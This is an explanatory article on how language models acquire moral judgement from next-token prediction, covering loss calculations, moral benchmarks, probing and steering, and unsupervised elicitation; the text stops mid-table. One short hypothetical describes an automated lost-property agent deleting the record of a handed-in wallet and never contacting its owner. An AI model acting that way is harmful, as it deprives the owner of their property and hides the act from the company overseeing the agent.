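# How Language Models Learn Moral Reasoning from Predicting Text

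## What does it mean to say that a model learned morality from text?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its probabilities fit a very large body of human writing, including books, news stories, computer code and arguments on web forums. Nobody marks the sentences in that writing as right or wrong. Even so, the resulting models give sensible verdicts on moral cases that don't appear in it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, takes it as clear that some moral understanding comes from predicting text. He finds it puzzling that models learn good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning.

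Whether it is fair to say that a model "learned morality from text" depends on what training does to the model, which ability "morality" refers to, and who decides which answers are good.

### Learning by prediction

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. For example, given the unfinished sentence "She found a wallet on the bus and handed it to the", a model might give "driver" a probability of 0.60, "police" 0.15 and "conductor" 0.05, and spread the remaining 0.20 over the rest of its vocabulary. These figures are illustrative.

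The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the text goes on with "driver", the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it goes on with "conductor", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. For a text of T tokens, the training loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

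Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the model's probability for token xₜ given all the tokens before it. After each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers L. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. For example, if writers follow those words with "driver" 60 times in 100, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "driver" a probability of 0.60.

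Nothing in the formula refers to right and wrong. If the sentence had said that the woman "kept the cash", the model would have lowered its loss by predicting "cash". Training pushes the model to estimate accurately what people write, whether kind or cruel. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) referred to David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. They thought it far from obvious that language modelling would give a model much grasp of what ought to be.

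This first and largest stage of training is pretraining, and a model trained only this way is a base model. A base model only continues text, but doing this well can require complex abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked answer to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned the procedure for long multiplication. Marks and colleagues also had a base model complete a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to represent what both characters believe and want. Marks and colleagues use the word persona for a character like these, real or fictional, that a model has learned to imitate and whose traits go together.

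A base model makes an awkward assistant because it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts it using people's ratings of its own answers.

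Post-training makes it hard to say where a moral ability came from. A finished assistant that condemns theft could have learned to do so in pretraining or in post-training, which includes a lot of explicit moral instruction. Researchers can get around this problem by testing base models, which have not been post-trained. They can also run the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments in its training, to see when an ability appears.

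It also matters whether later training teaches a model something new or only draws out an ability it already has, which researchers call elicitation. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, start from the idea that pretrained models already represent many human concepts richly, so later training need only elicit them. In practice, a set of labelled examples can do some of both, so the distinction is not sharp.

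### Judgement, reasoning and disposition

Suppose someone finds a wallet in the street, with cash and a driving licence in it, and asks a language model whether it would be fine to keep it. The reply "No, that would be wrong" is a moral judgement, a verdict that an act, motive or person is right, wrong, good or bad. Writers have condemned keeping a found wallet many times, so a model could answer correctly if it had stored only the pairing of "found wallet" with "give it back".

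Moral reasoning means judging a new case by weighing the considerations that bear on it. A researcher can test for it by changing the details of a case. Suppose a man offers to return a woman's lost wallet, but he is the former husband she moved house to escape, and the licence inside shows her new address. A system that weighed these considerations would not approve of giving him the wallet, whereas one that had only learned to pair returning lost wallets with approval still would. Changing the wallet's colour should not affect the judgement.

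Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for better tests, describes the same gap in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet. He separates moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to a spouse may be acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system would respond to changes in the lie's purpose but not to changes in the day.

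Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break moral reasoning into steps: picking out the features of a case that matter, weighing them, giving reasons and reaching a verdict. They object that most tests do the first step for the model, because the scenario already highlights the moral features. The wallet story does this too, since its writer chose to mention the former husband. A bystander would have had to notice that something was wrong.

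A moral disposition is a tendency to act on moral judgements. Suppose the same model runs a bus company's lost-property office as an automated agent, with instructions to keep costs down, and someone hands in a wallet with the owner's address inside. The model might delete the record of the wallet and never write to the owner, although it would condemn that conduct if a user described it. Conversely, Lazar points out that someone may be terrible at understanding reasons and still be inclined to do the right thing.

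Published work does not use these terms consistently. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, while May's definition concerns the grounds of an output. A headline about a model's "moral competence" may therefore refer to its verdicts, its reasoning or its behaviour, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others.

### What counts as a good answer

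In most of this research, good moral reasoning means agreement with the considered judgement of human raters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the labels of paid online workers or the opinions of experts. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Ten tested whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds even if it matched no particular reference answer.

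A model can agree with its raters and still be wrong. If it perfectly predicted the moral opinions of eighteenth-century slave traders, a panel of slave traders would give it full marks, but it would be wrong about slavery. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with mathematics, where predicting the answers people give, including their errors, does not make a system good at the subject.

Snoswell and colleagues also point out that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so a single reference answer exists only after someone has combined their views. Different methods of combining them give different answers, and the combined verdicts can contradict one another. The researchers would rather test whether a model's verdicts and mistakes are reasonable, whether it can justify its verdicts, and whether it treats similar cases alike. *MoReBench* (2025) partly does this by scoring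 a model's reasoning against criteria that philosophers wrote for each case. Those criteria are still human judgements, though more carefully considered ones. A model's agreement with human answers is most informative on clear-cut cases, where nearly everyone gives the same verdict, and least informative on dilemmas.

This leaves open whether any moral judgement is true independently of what people think. That question belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims are. A finding that a model agrees with people is compatible with either answer. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, included the question among the possible objections to their own moral judgement system. Lazar does not assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers.

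### Tests of moral knowledge

The ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 scenarios in five parts.

| Part | Approximate size | What the model must decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 27,000 | Whether a reason justifies unequal treatment, or whether a claim to deserve something is reasonable | Cleaning the boss's house daily does not earn a new car |
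| Virtue | 40,000 | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | Holding the lift for a running man is polite |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 25,000 | Whether an excuse cancels a request, or whether a duty belongs to a role | Teachers should give feedback, not let students cheat |
| Utilitarianism | 23,000 pairs | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Eating a sour apple beats eating a laundry pod |
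| Commonsense morality | 21,000 | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | Breaking into a building is wrong |

For the utilitarian part, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to give each scenario s a pleasantness score U(s). When people prefer s₁ to s₂, the loss is −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. This is the same penalty as in next-token prediction, applied to a choice between two scenarios. In the justice, virtue and deontology parts, a group of related items counts as correct only if the model classifies every item correctly. Random guessing therefore scores between 6 and 8 per cent in these parts, compared with 50 per cent in the other two.

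Hendrycks and colleagues kept hard dilemmas out of the main benchmark. Workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. They took the longer commonsense cases from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether a poster behaved badly, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. A typical item depends on ordinary knowledge, such as that picking up a penny from the street is usually fine but taking the cash from a wallet lying there is not.

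The annotators came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators who took the commonsense test matched its labels 93.9 per cent of the time. A high score thus indicates a grasp of what English speakers in a few countries find uncontroversial. Snoswell and colleagues add that newer models' training data may include widely available benchmarks, which would make a high score less impressive.

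The Commonsense Norm Bank is larger and covers more kinds of judgement. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used its 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations to train a system called Delphi to predict such judgements. Each answer is a yes or no, or a short phrase such as "it is rude". About 1.5 million items come from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from the commonsense part of ETHICS. Because the Norm Bank includes items from ETHICS, results on the two benchmarks are not fully independent. Most of the raters were educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues released the collection without endorsing the judgements in it.

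Critics have questioned whether all of Delphi's training data is about morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) cites two of Delphi's verdicts: that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions, though this is a better reason to include judgments about rudeness than advice about allergies.

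Moral Foundations Theory describes what people moralise about and contains no test items of its own. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, credits it to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and uses it to compare the value judgements of models from most major providers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, list its five foundations: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. Care (suffering) and Fairness (cheating and unequal treatment) form the "individualizing" group. Loyalty to one's group, respect for Authority, and Sanctity (purity and degradation) form the "binding" group. Some psychologists reject this division and hold that moral judgements are largely about perceived harm. The theory sorts moral concerns without ranking them, so a model that reproduces the five foundations has captured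 a pattern in human opinion, whether or not those opinions are right.

### Looking inside the model

Tests of this kind compare a model's answers with people's. Other methods examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain particular information. A researcher might run a model on a thousand scenarios, half of them about harm, record the activations h for each, and fit a formula such as σ(w·h + b) to tell the two halves apart. If the formula also works on new scenarios, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, though the model may not use it.

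A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations along which a concept varies. To find one for Care, Yu and colleagues ran models on scenarios about Care and on comparison scenarios, which involved other foundations or mere breaches of convention. They recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (average of h over Care scenarios) − (average of h over comparison scenarios)

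They then scaled v to length one. For example, if each activation had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), which scales to the direction (1, 0). The dot product v·h then measures how far a new text's activation h lies along that direction.

Steering adds the direction v while the model runs, replacing h with h′ = h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses it. Yu and colleagues found that the model's moral verdicts shifted as expected, which shows that changes along that direction can cause changes in the output. A probe alone cannot establish this. Strong steering can also damage a model more broadly, so Yu and colleagues checked whether its other abilities were preserved.

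## Why would predicting the next word require a grasp of right and wrong?

The training loss has no term for right and wrong, so pretraining can give a model a moral ability only if that ability helps it predict text. The argument that it does help has four steps:

1. People's writing is full of praise, blame, excuses, apologies, promises and verdicts.
2. Which of these comes next depends partly on the moral features of what the text has just described, such as whether someone broke a promise or meant to cause harm.
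3. A model whose activations track those features can predict better than a model whose activations do not.
4. Training shifts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it tends to produce activations that track those features.

Suppose that in a short story, Nadia tells her brother Tom she is applying for another job and asks him to keep it quiet. That evening Tom tells her manager. The text stops at "When Nadia rings him the next day, he feels". "Ashamed" is a natural next word, but it would be a strange one if Nadia had asked Tom to pass the news on. Neither version contains the word "betrayed", so a model has to connect what Tom did with what Nadia asked to predict the right word in each.

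### What a model saves by registering a betrayal

Suppose that a tenth of stories like this contain a betrayal, and that "ashamed" comes next in 40 per cent of those and in 1 per cent of the rest. (These figures are illustrative.) A model that cannot tell the two kinds of story apart does best by giving "ashamed" its overall frequency every time: 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049, or about 0.05. A model that registers the betrayal can give it 0.40. When the next word is in fact "ashamed", their losses are:

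- without the betrayal: −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00
- with the betrayal: −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92

The loss falls by ln(0.40/0.05) = ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the reduction is exactly 3 bits.

The average reduction in loss is smaller, because 60 per cent of the betrayal stories continue with some other word, and on those the model that gave "ashamed" a higher probability does slightly worse. If both models divide the remaining probability among the other words in the same proportions, the average reduction over all the betrayal stories is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.05) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.95), or about 0.56 nats.

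Half a nat on one word is very little, but developers train models on trillions of words. The largest models in OLMo-2, an openly documented family, learned from about 6 trillion tokens. If a moral feature of the text affected just one token in 10,000, representing it would still lower the loss on 600 million tokens. Those tokens push the model's parameters in a similar direction, while the accidental details of particular stories push in different directions and tend to cancel out. One internal feature can also improve many predictions. A model that represents Tom's act as a betrayal will better predict his apology, Nadia's angry reply and an advice columnist's verdict. Storing each of these associations separately would use more of the model's limited capacity and would not help with a betrayal described in new words.

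The first step of the argument may overstate how much people moralise. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) used a phone app to record random snippets of 542 Americans' days for *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. Trained coders found moral content in only 4.7 per cent of 50,961 snippets, even though they counted "I love you" as moral content. A computer analysis of 111,886 Facebook posts found moral content in 2.2 per cent. People estimated the share in their own conversations at about 21.5 per cent.

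Novels, court reports and forum quarrels probably contain more moral content than small talk, and if only 2 per cent of a 6-trillion-token training set had such content, that would be 120 billion tokens. But grammar and topic affect almost every word, so moral features can account for only a small part of a model's improvement during training. The argument that prediction requires a grasp of right and wrong is therefore more persuasive for large models with a lot of training text than for small ones, which may have no capacity to spare for moral features.

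Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applies the same reasoning to emotions. A character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated, so a model that represents guilt predicts the story better. In the full paper of the same title, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then deriving a direction for each emotion from the average activations. The direction for "guilty" raises the probability of "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". It also responds to a message from someone who went to a party and forgot to ring their mother on her birthday, though the message never mentions guilt. Anthropic reports that the emotion directions come from pretraining, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 has also been through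 post-training. Feeling guilty differs from judging that an act was wrong, but to represent either one, a model usually has to register that somebody let somebody else down.

### Modelling the writer

The next word in Nadia's story also depends on who is telling it. A narrator who admires ruthlessness might call Tom "clever". Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that a model predicting text has to infer something about the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) he pictures a writer with beliefs B and desires D, who forms an intention I and expresses it in an utterance U. During training the model receives only the utterances, so it fits their overall distribution:

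p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D), summed over all B, D and I

The best way to predict how a text continues is to infer its author's likely beliefs, desires and intentions from the text so far. Andreas gives the example of a text whose author believes that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model must predict what else such a person would believe. Similarly, a model can write a good continuation of an essay in favour of flogging only if it can predict what the essay's author would count as a good reason.

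Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they conflicted. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors. A probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98 per cent of new articles. When he started the network from the average state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time. The network had learned which statements went together because that made each article easier to predict, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself.

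Product reviews give a more natural example. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. That unit predicted whether the star rating was high or low with 92 per cent accuracy, although the network had never received the ratings. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. A review resembles a moral verdict because the writer describes something and then approves or disapproves of it, though liking a pair of trousers is much simpler than condemning a betrayal. Andreas warns that experiments like these, all of which used English, reveal only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

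His account also limits what we can conclude from the argument from prediction. A perfect predictor would continue an abolitionist's pamphlet and a slave trader's letters equally well. It would need to distinguish personas like these, but the loss would not favour either.

### Norms inside the meaning of words

Harry Law makes the stronger claim in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) that a model cannot learn a language well without learning the norms of the people who speak it. He calls these norms "normative structure" and includes among them moral evaluation, standards of evidence, social conventions and the rules of cooperation. A promise binds the person who makes it, and an accusation calls for a response. Someone who makes an excuse accepts a standard and gives a reason for falling short of it. If Tom says, "I only told him because I panicked", a listener who doesn't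 know that Tom should have kept quiet won't realize he is making an excuse.

Law draws on the view that the meaning of words depends on how people use them. If so, semantics (what words literally mean) may not be separable from pragmatics (what people do and convey with them in context), and a model that learns semantics will also learn pragmatics. He infers that pretraining leaves models inclined to behave well, but this is a further claim about disposition and needs its own evidence.

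Law's case is most convincing for what he calls the thin end of normative structure, such as the difference between a threat and a request. He admits that mastering pragmatics may not give a model the thick end, meaning full views about what is fair, honest or harmful, and suggests only that the two ends may be continuous. One of his own examples shows a wide gap between them. He writes that a model learns from millions of posts like "taxes are dumb" that "taxes" sits close to negative evaluation, but a model could learn that association without any idea of when a tax is unfair.

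Law also says he would accept that pretraining had produced no normative structure if changing the framing of a prompt did not affect how human-like a base model's behaviour was. This test is too easy to pass, since even a crude model of word frequencies gives different continuations to different prompts.

### The objection from distributional semantics

Guangliang Liu and colleagues doubt that learning from text teaches a model as much about morality as Law supposes. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), they start from distributional semantics, the theory that words have similar meanings if they occur in similar contexts. They argue that language models capture this kind of meaning, whereas morality is a matter of pragmatics, which depends on context and inference. For example, annotators of the Social Chemistry collection labeled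 both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as Authority, though the wording has almost nothing in common. They call this mismatch the "pragmatic dilemma" and predict that a model will handle a new moral case correctly only if its training examples include a very similar one.

Their first experiments used BERT, an older and much smaller model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained it on 7,500 examples to name the moral foundation behind a situation or a rule of thumb, and compared this with sentiment analysis, which involves deciding whether a text is positive or negative. BERT did far better on its training examples than on new ones in the moral tasks, a gap that hardly appeared for sentiment. They then simplified the moral tasks to two categories and enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy rose towards 100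 per cent on sentiment, but it improved only marginally on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of prompts and replies with moral annotations, and not at all on Social Chemistry.

The labels may be part of the problem, because a model might understand a situation well and still fail to guess how annotators labeled it. It is far from obvious, for example, that throwing a child out of his own party is about Authority rather than Care. The two-category version is even odder, because in Social Chemistry one category is Loyalty and the other combines the remaining four foundations.

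In a second set of experiments, Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write rules of thumb and judgements. For each test case they drew a random sample of training cases and scored each one:

S = cos(h_train, h_test) × p(training answer | training situation)

The first factor measures how similar the model's activations are for the two situations, and the second measures how well the model has learned the training case. The model gave more probability to the answers from the higher-scoring half of the sample in 91.2 to 99.8 per cent of test cases. Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by similarity to cases they have already learned.

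This is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem. A model computes its answer from its activations, so situations with similar activations will tend to get similar answers, whatever makes the activations similar. The result would be the same if the activations grouped situations by whether they involved a betrayal. A follow-up measure was how many of the ten most helpful training cases had the same label as the test case. This is also weak evidence, because even for sentiment only half of them did, which is what chance would give with two labels.

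Their last result bears more directly on prediction. Training Mistral on the moral tasks raised its perplexity on ordinary web text more than training it on sentiment did. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average next-token loss, so the moral training made the model worse at predicting text. If the model had already learned the same distinctions from prediction, one would expect a smaller increase. But the tasks also differ in the form and length of their answers, which could account for some of the increase.

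### How wide is the gap?

*Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, a later paper by the same group (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that more text can bridge the gap. The group trained two small Llama models to say whether they agreed with a reply, disagreed or were neutral. Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. Some models learned to answer directly from the exchange, while others learned from examples that spelled out the intermediate steps: what the relevant moral foundations mean, what the reply implies, and how that implication upholds or violates them.

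| Training method | Accuracy, 1-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the verdict | 15.1–49.8% | 16.0–24.9% |
| Straight to the verdict, with the correct moral foundations supplied | 8.0–33.5% | 25.2–39.0% |
| Inference steps spelled out | 63.7–64.5% | 63.9–67.6% |

The ranges cover training sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 23,500 examples. Most of the direct-verdict scores are below chance, which suggests a fault in that training as well as a gap in understanding, so the improvement probably overstates how much the steps helped. Liu, Chen and colleagues had another language model, deepseek-chat, write the steps after telling it the correct verdict, and explaining a known verdict is easier than reaching one. Even so, deepseek-chat had itself learned from text, and it could state the implicit context that they theorize such systems lack.

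In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), Yu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether pretraining teaches pragmatics by giving 22 models pairs of replies that amount to the same answer. For example, when asked whether they are going to the gym, one person says they have been slacking off and need to catch up, while another asks, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain what each speaker meant and why someone might choose that reply. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, as graded by GPT-4.1, and scores generally reached 8 or more after post-training. On an older yes-or-no test of implied meaning, OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5 and 75.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-3. These results count against the premise that learning from text stops at literal meaning, although understanding a sarcastic reply is not moral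 reasoning.

The two sides agree that a model learns from which words occur together, but disagree about how much it can learn that way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lends some support to Liu's view. In the models it examined, the relations between moral foundations reflected the statistics of the training text and showed no sign of moral foundations theory's division into individualizing and binding groups. However, there were only ten possible ways to split the foundations, so the test was too weak to rule the division out. Patterns of co-occurrence across whole stories also contain much more information than the words that tend to appear near a single word. For example, "ashamed" follows a request for secrecy combined with a disclosure, and a model that learns this combination has learned something about betrayal.

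Liu's experiments mostly measure how well a model generalises from a few thousand labelled examples, not what it has learned from trillions of words. Yu and colleagues found separable directions for all five moral foundations in models that had only been pretrained. The objection does show that a model won't necessarily learn moral features just because they would help it predict text.

### Shallow cues

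A model can also lower its loss without registering any betrayal. Words such as "secret" and "behind her back" often come before "ashamed". Suppose a model that only notices such words gives "ashamed" a probability of 0.30. That lowers its loss by ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.79 nats, of the 2.08 available. Registering the betrayal raises the probability to 0.40, which lowers the loss by only another ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29 nats. The pressure to register the betrayal comes mainly from texts where the cues mislead, like the version in which Nadia wants Tom to pass on her news.

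In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, to find features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features were detecting a shallow cue, the word "morally". The moral prompts ended in "is morally", and in one small Llama model, changing that last word to "typically" cut the features' average activation from 0.150 to 0.007. Adding "morally" to neutral prompts, about things like the weather, raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

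The models' verdicts did not depend on the word "morally" alone. Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 models. They compared moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, with pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. When the prompt included "morally", the heads that influenced the moral verdicts accounted for the same share of the effect on both kinds of pair (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs (0.90). Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

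The same models usually identified the relevant standard, giving the annotators' answer the highest probability among the five standards 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Information about the standard had little influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models where Liga and colleagues removed or swapped it, the preference for the better act in a moral pair fell by only 2 to 11 per cent.

The training loss would reward something like a general sense of what others approve and disapprove of. People feel ashamed of rude remarks and careless blunders as well as betrayals, so this general sense provides much of the improvement in prediction. This fits Law's broad notion of normative structure, which includes morality, manners and standards of evidence, better than it fits the idea that prediction gives a model a separate faculty for right and wrong.

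## Can a model that has only been pretrained tell right from wrong?

In 2020 and 2021, the researchers who built the best-known moral benchmarks believed that language models had little moral ability until they were trained on moral examples. Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with a few solved examples from the ETHICS benchmark. It answered 73.3 per cent of the commonsense items correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It scored between 15 and 18 per cent on the justice, deontology and virtue parts, where a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. It averaged 39.3 per cent across all five parts. The best of the smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of labelled scenarios averaged 71.0 per cent.

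Jiang and colleagues' Delphi experiment supported the same conclusion. Delphi matched the raters' answers on 92.8 per cent of new items from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. Delphi labelled killing a bear to save a child acceptable, but killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models trained on web text lack a moral sense and need "moral textbooks".

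Neither comparison was a fair test of pretraining. Delphi had been trained on a huge number of judgements from the same collection, so it had also learned any habits the raters had, while GPT-3 had only a prompt to show it the task. GPT-3 may also have learned more about morality than its average ETHICS score suggested. On a harder set of commonsense items, which Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered to remove shallow cues, it scored 66.0 per cent, while the best fine-tuned model scored 63.4.

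Scores have risen a lot since then. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), four chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, score roughly 88 to 96 per cent on ETHICS items, depending on the prompt. But all four have been post-trained, so evidence from base models is more useful here. It suggests that base models can tell right from wrong in clear-cut cases, although asking them directly often fails to show this.

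### Why a direct question works badly

To test a base model, researchers turn each item into a text for it to finish. In one ETHICS item, the narrator gives expired meat to a neighbour's dog. The prompt then adds the claim "What I did was clearly wrong" and ends with "I think this Claim is". The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. A test with no solved examples in the prompt is called zero-shot.

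A chat model has learned to treat such a text as a question to answer correctly, but a base model only estimates how the text would continue. The text might be an answer key or a survey that someone filled in carelessly, and the prompt does not show which. The model may also give "True" a higher probability than "False" after almost any claim, just because writers use "True" more often in that position.

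Tiny details of the prompt can also lower a model's scores. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reports that the prompts in an earlier team's experiments ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat the space before a word as part of the word, so a separate space tends to come before a number. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if the prompt ends with an extra space, it continues with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved zero-shot scores slightly.

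A prompt's wording can affect even a chat model's score on moral questions. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), GPT-4 judged 95 per cent of the short commonsense stories correctly when asked about ethical acceptability, but only 78 per cent when asked whether the narrator did the right thing. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt's wording as much as the model's moral judgement.

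### Internal Coherence Maximization

One way around the problem is to put solved examples in the prompt, but if people supply the answers, those answers might teach the model something. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no human answers. ICM searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and where the base model can predict each label well from the others.

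The method scores a set of labelled items D as follows:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its current label ("True" or "False"), and P is the probability the base model gives that label when the prompt contains all the other labeled items. I(D) counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

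They illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking unit tests (cheating on automatic checks of computer code) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Only one claim in each pair can be true. Suppose we mark honesty and hacking as the harmless options. The labels don't fit together, so the model might give each one a probability of only 0.3 after seeing the other three, and the sum of the logarithms is 4 × ln 0.3, or about −4.8. If we mark lying and hacking as harmless, the labels at least follow a pattern, and with probabilities of 0.6 the sum is about −2.0. Marking honesty and correct code as harmless also fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". With probabilities of 0.9, the sum is about −0.4, the highest of the three. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

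Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, because 2,000 items have 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them. ICM builds up a good set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. It picks another item, or one that already has a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the permitted combinations of labels for the conflicting items and chooses the one with the highest score.
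4. It keeps the change if U goes up. If U goes down by an amount d, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has labelled the collection.

The fourth step stops the search from getting stuck with poor early labels. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the first iteration and about a 1 per cent chance at the 2,000th. Researchers can use the finished labels directly or fine-tune the model on them.

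Wen and colleagues first tried ICM outside ethics. On a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model fine-tuned on its own ICM labels reached 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the correct answers. They also built a task that ICM should fail. They secretly counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the rule had nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent enough to organise its answers. If it recovers people's moral verdicts, then the distinction between right and wrong, or something that closely follows it, must be salient after pretraining.

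### Moral verdicts from four base models

Alizadeh and colleagues ran that test on four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They used 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and 4,096 items from ETHICS, 1,024 from each part except virtue. They compared ICM's labels with human labels and with the answers of the base models and their chat versions.

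On the Norm Bank, the smaller Llama base model did only slightly better than chance when asked directly, and the larger one reached about 75 per cent. The Llama chat versions scored about 8 points higher than the base models. With ICM, all four base models reached at least 81 per cent, better than any chat version, even those given many solved examples. ICM also did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and for three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better.

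The improvement on ETHICS varied more between the parts:

| Type of item | Base model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
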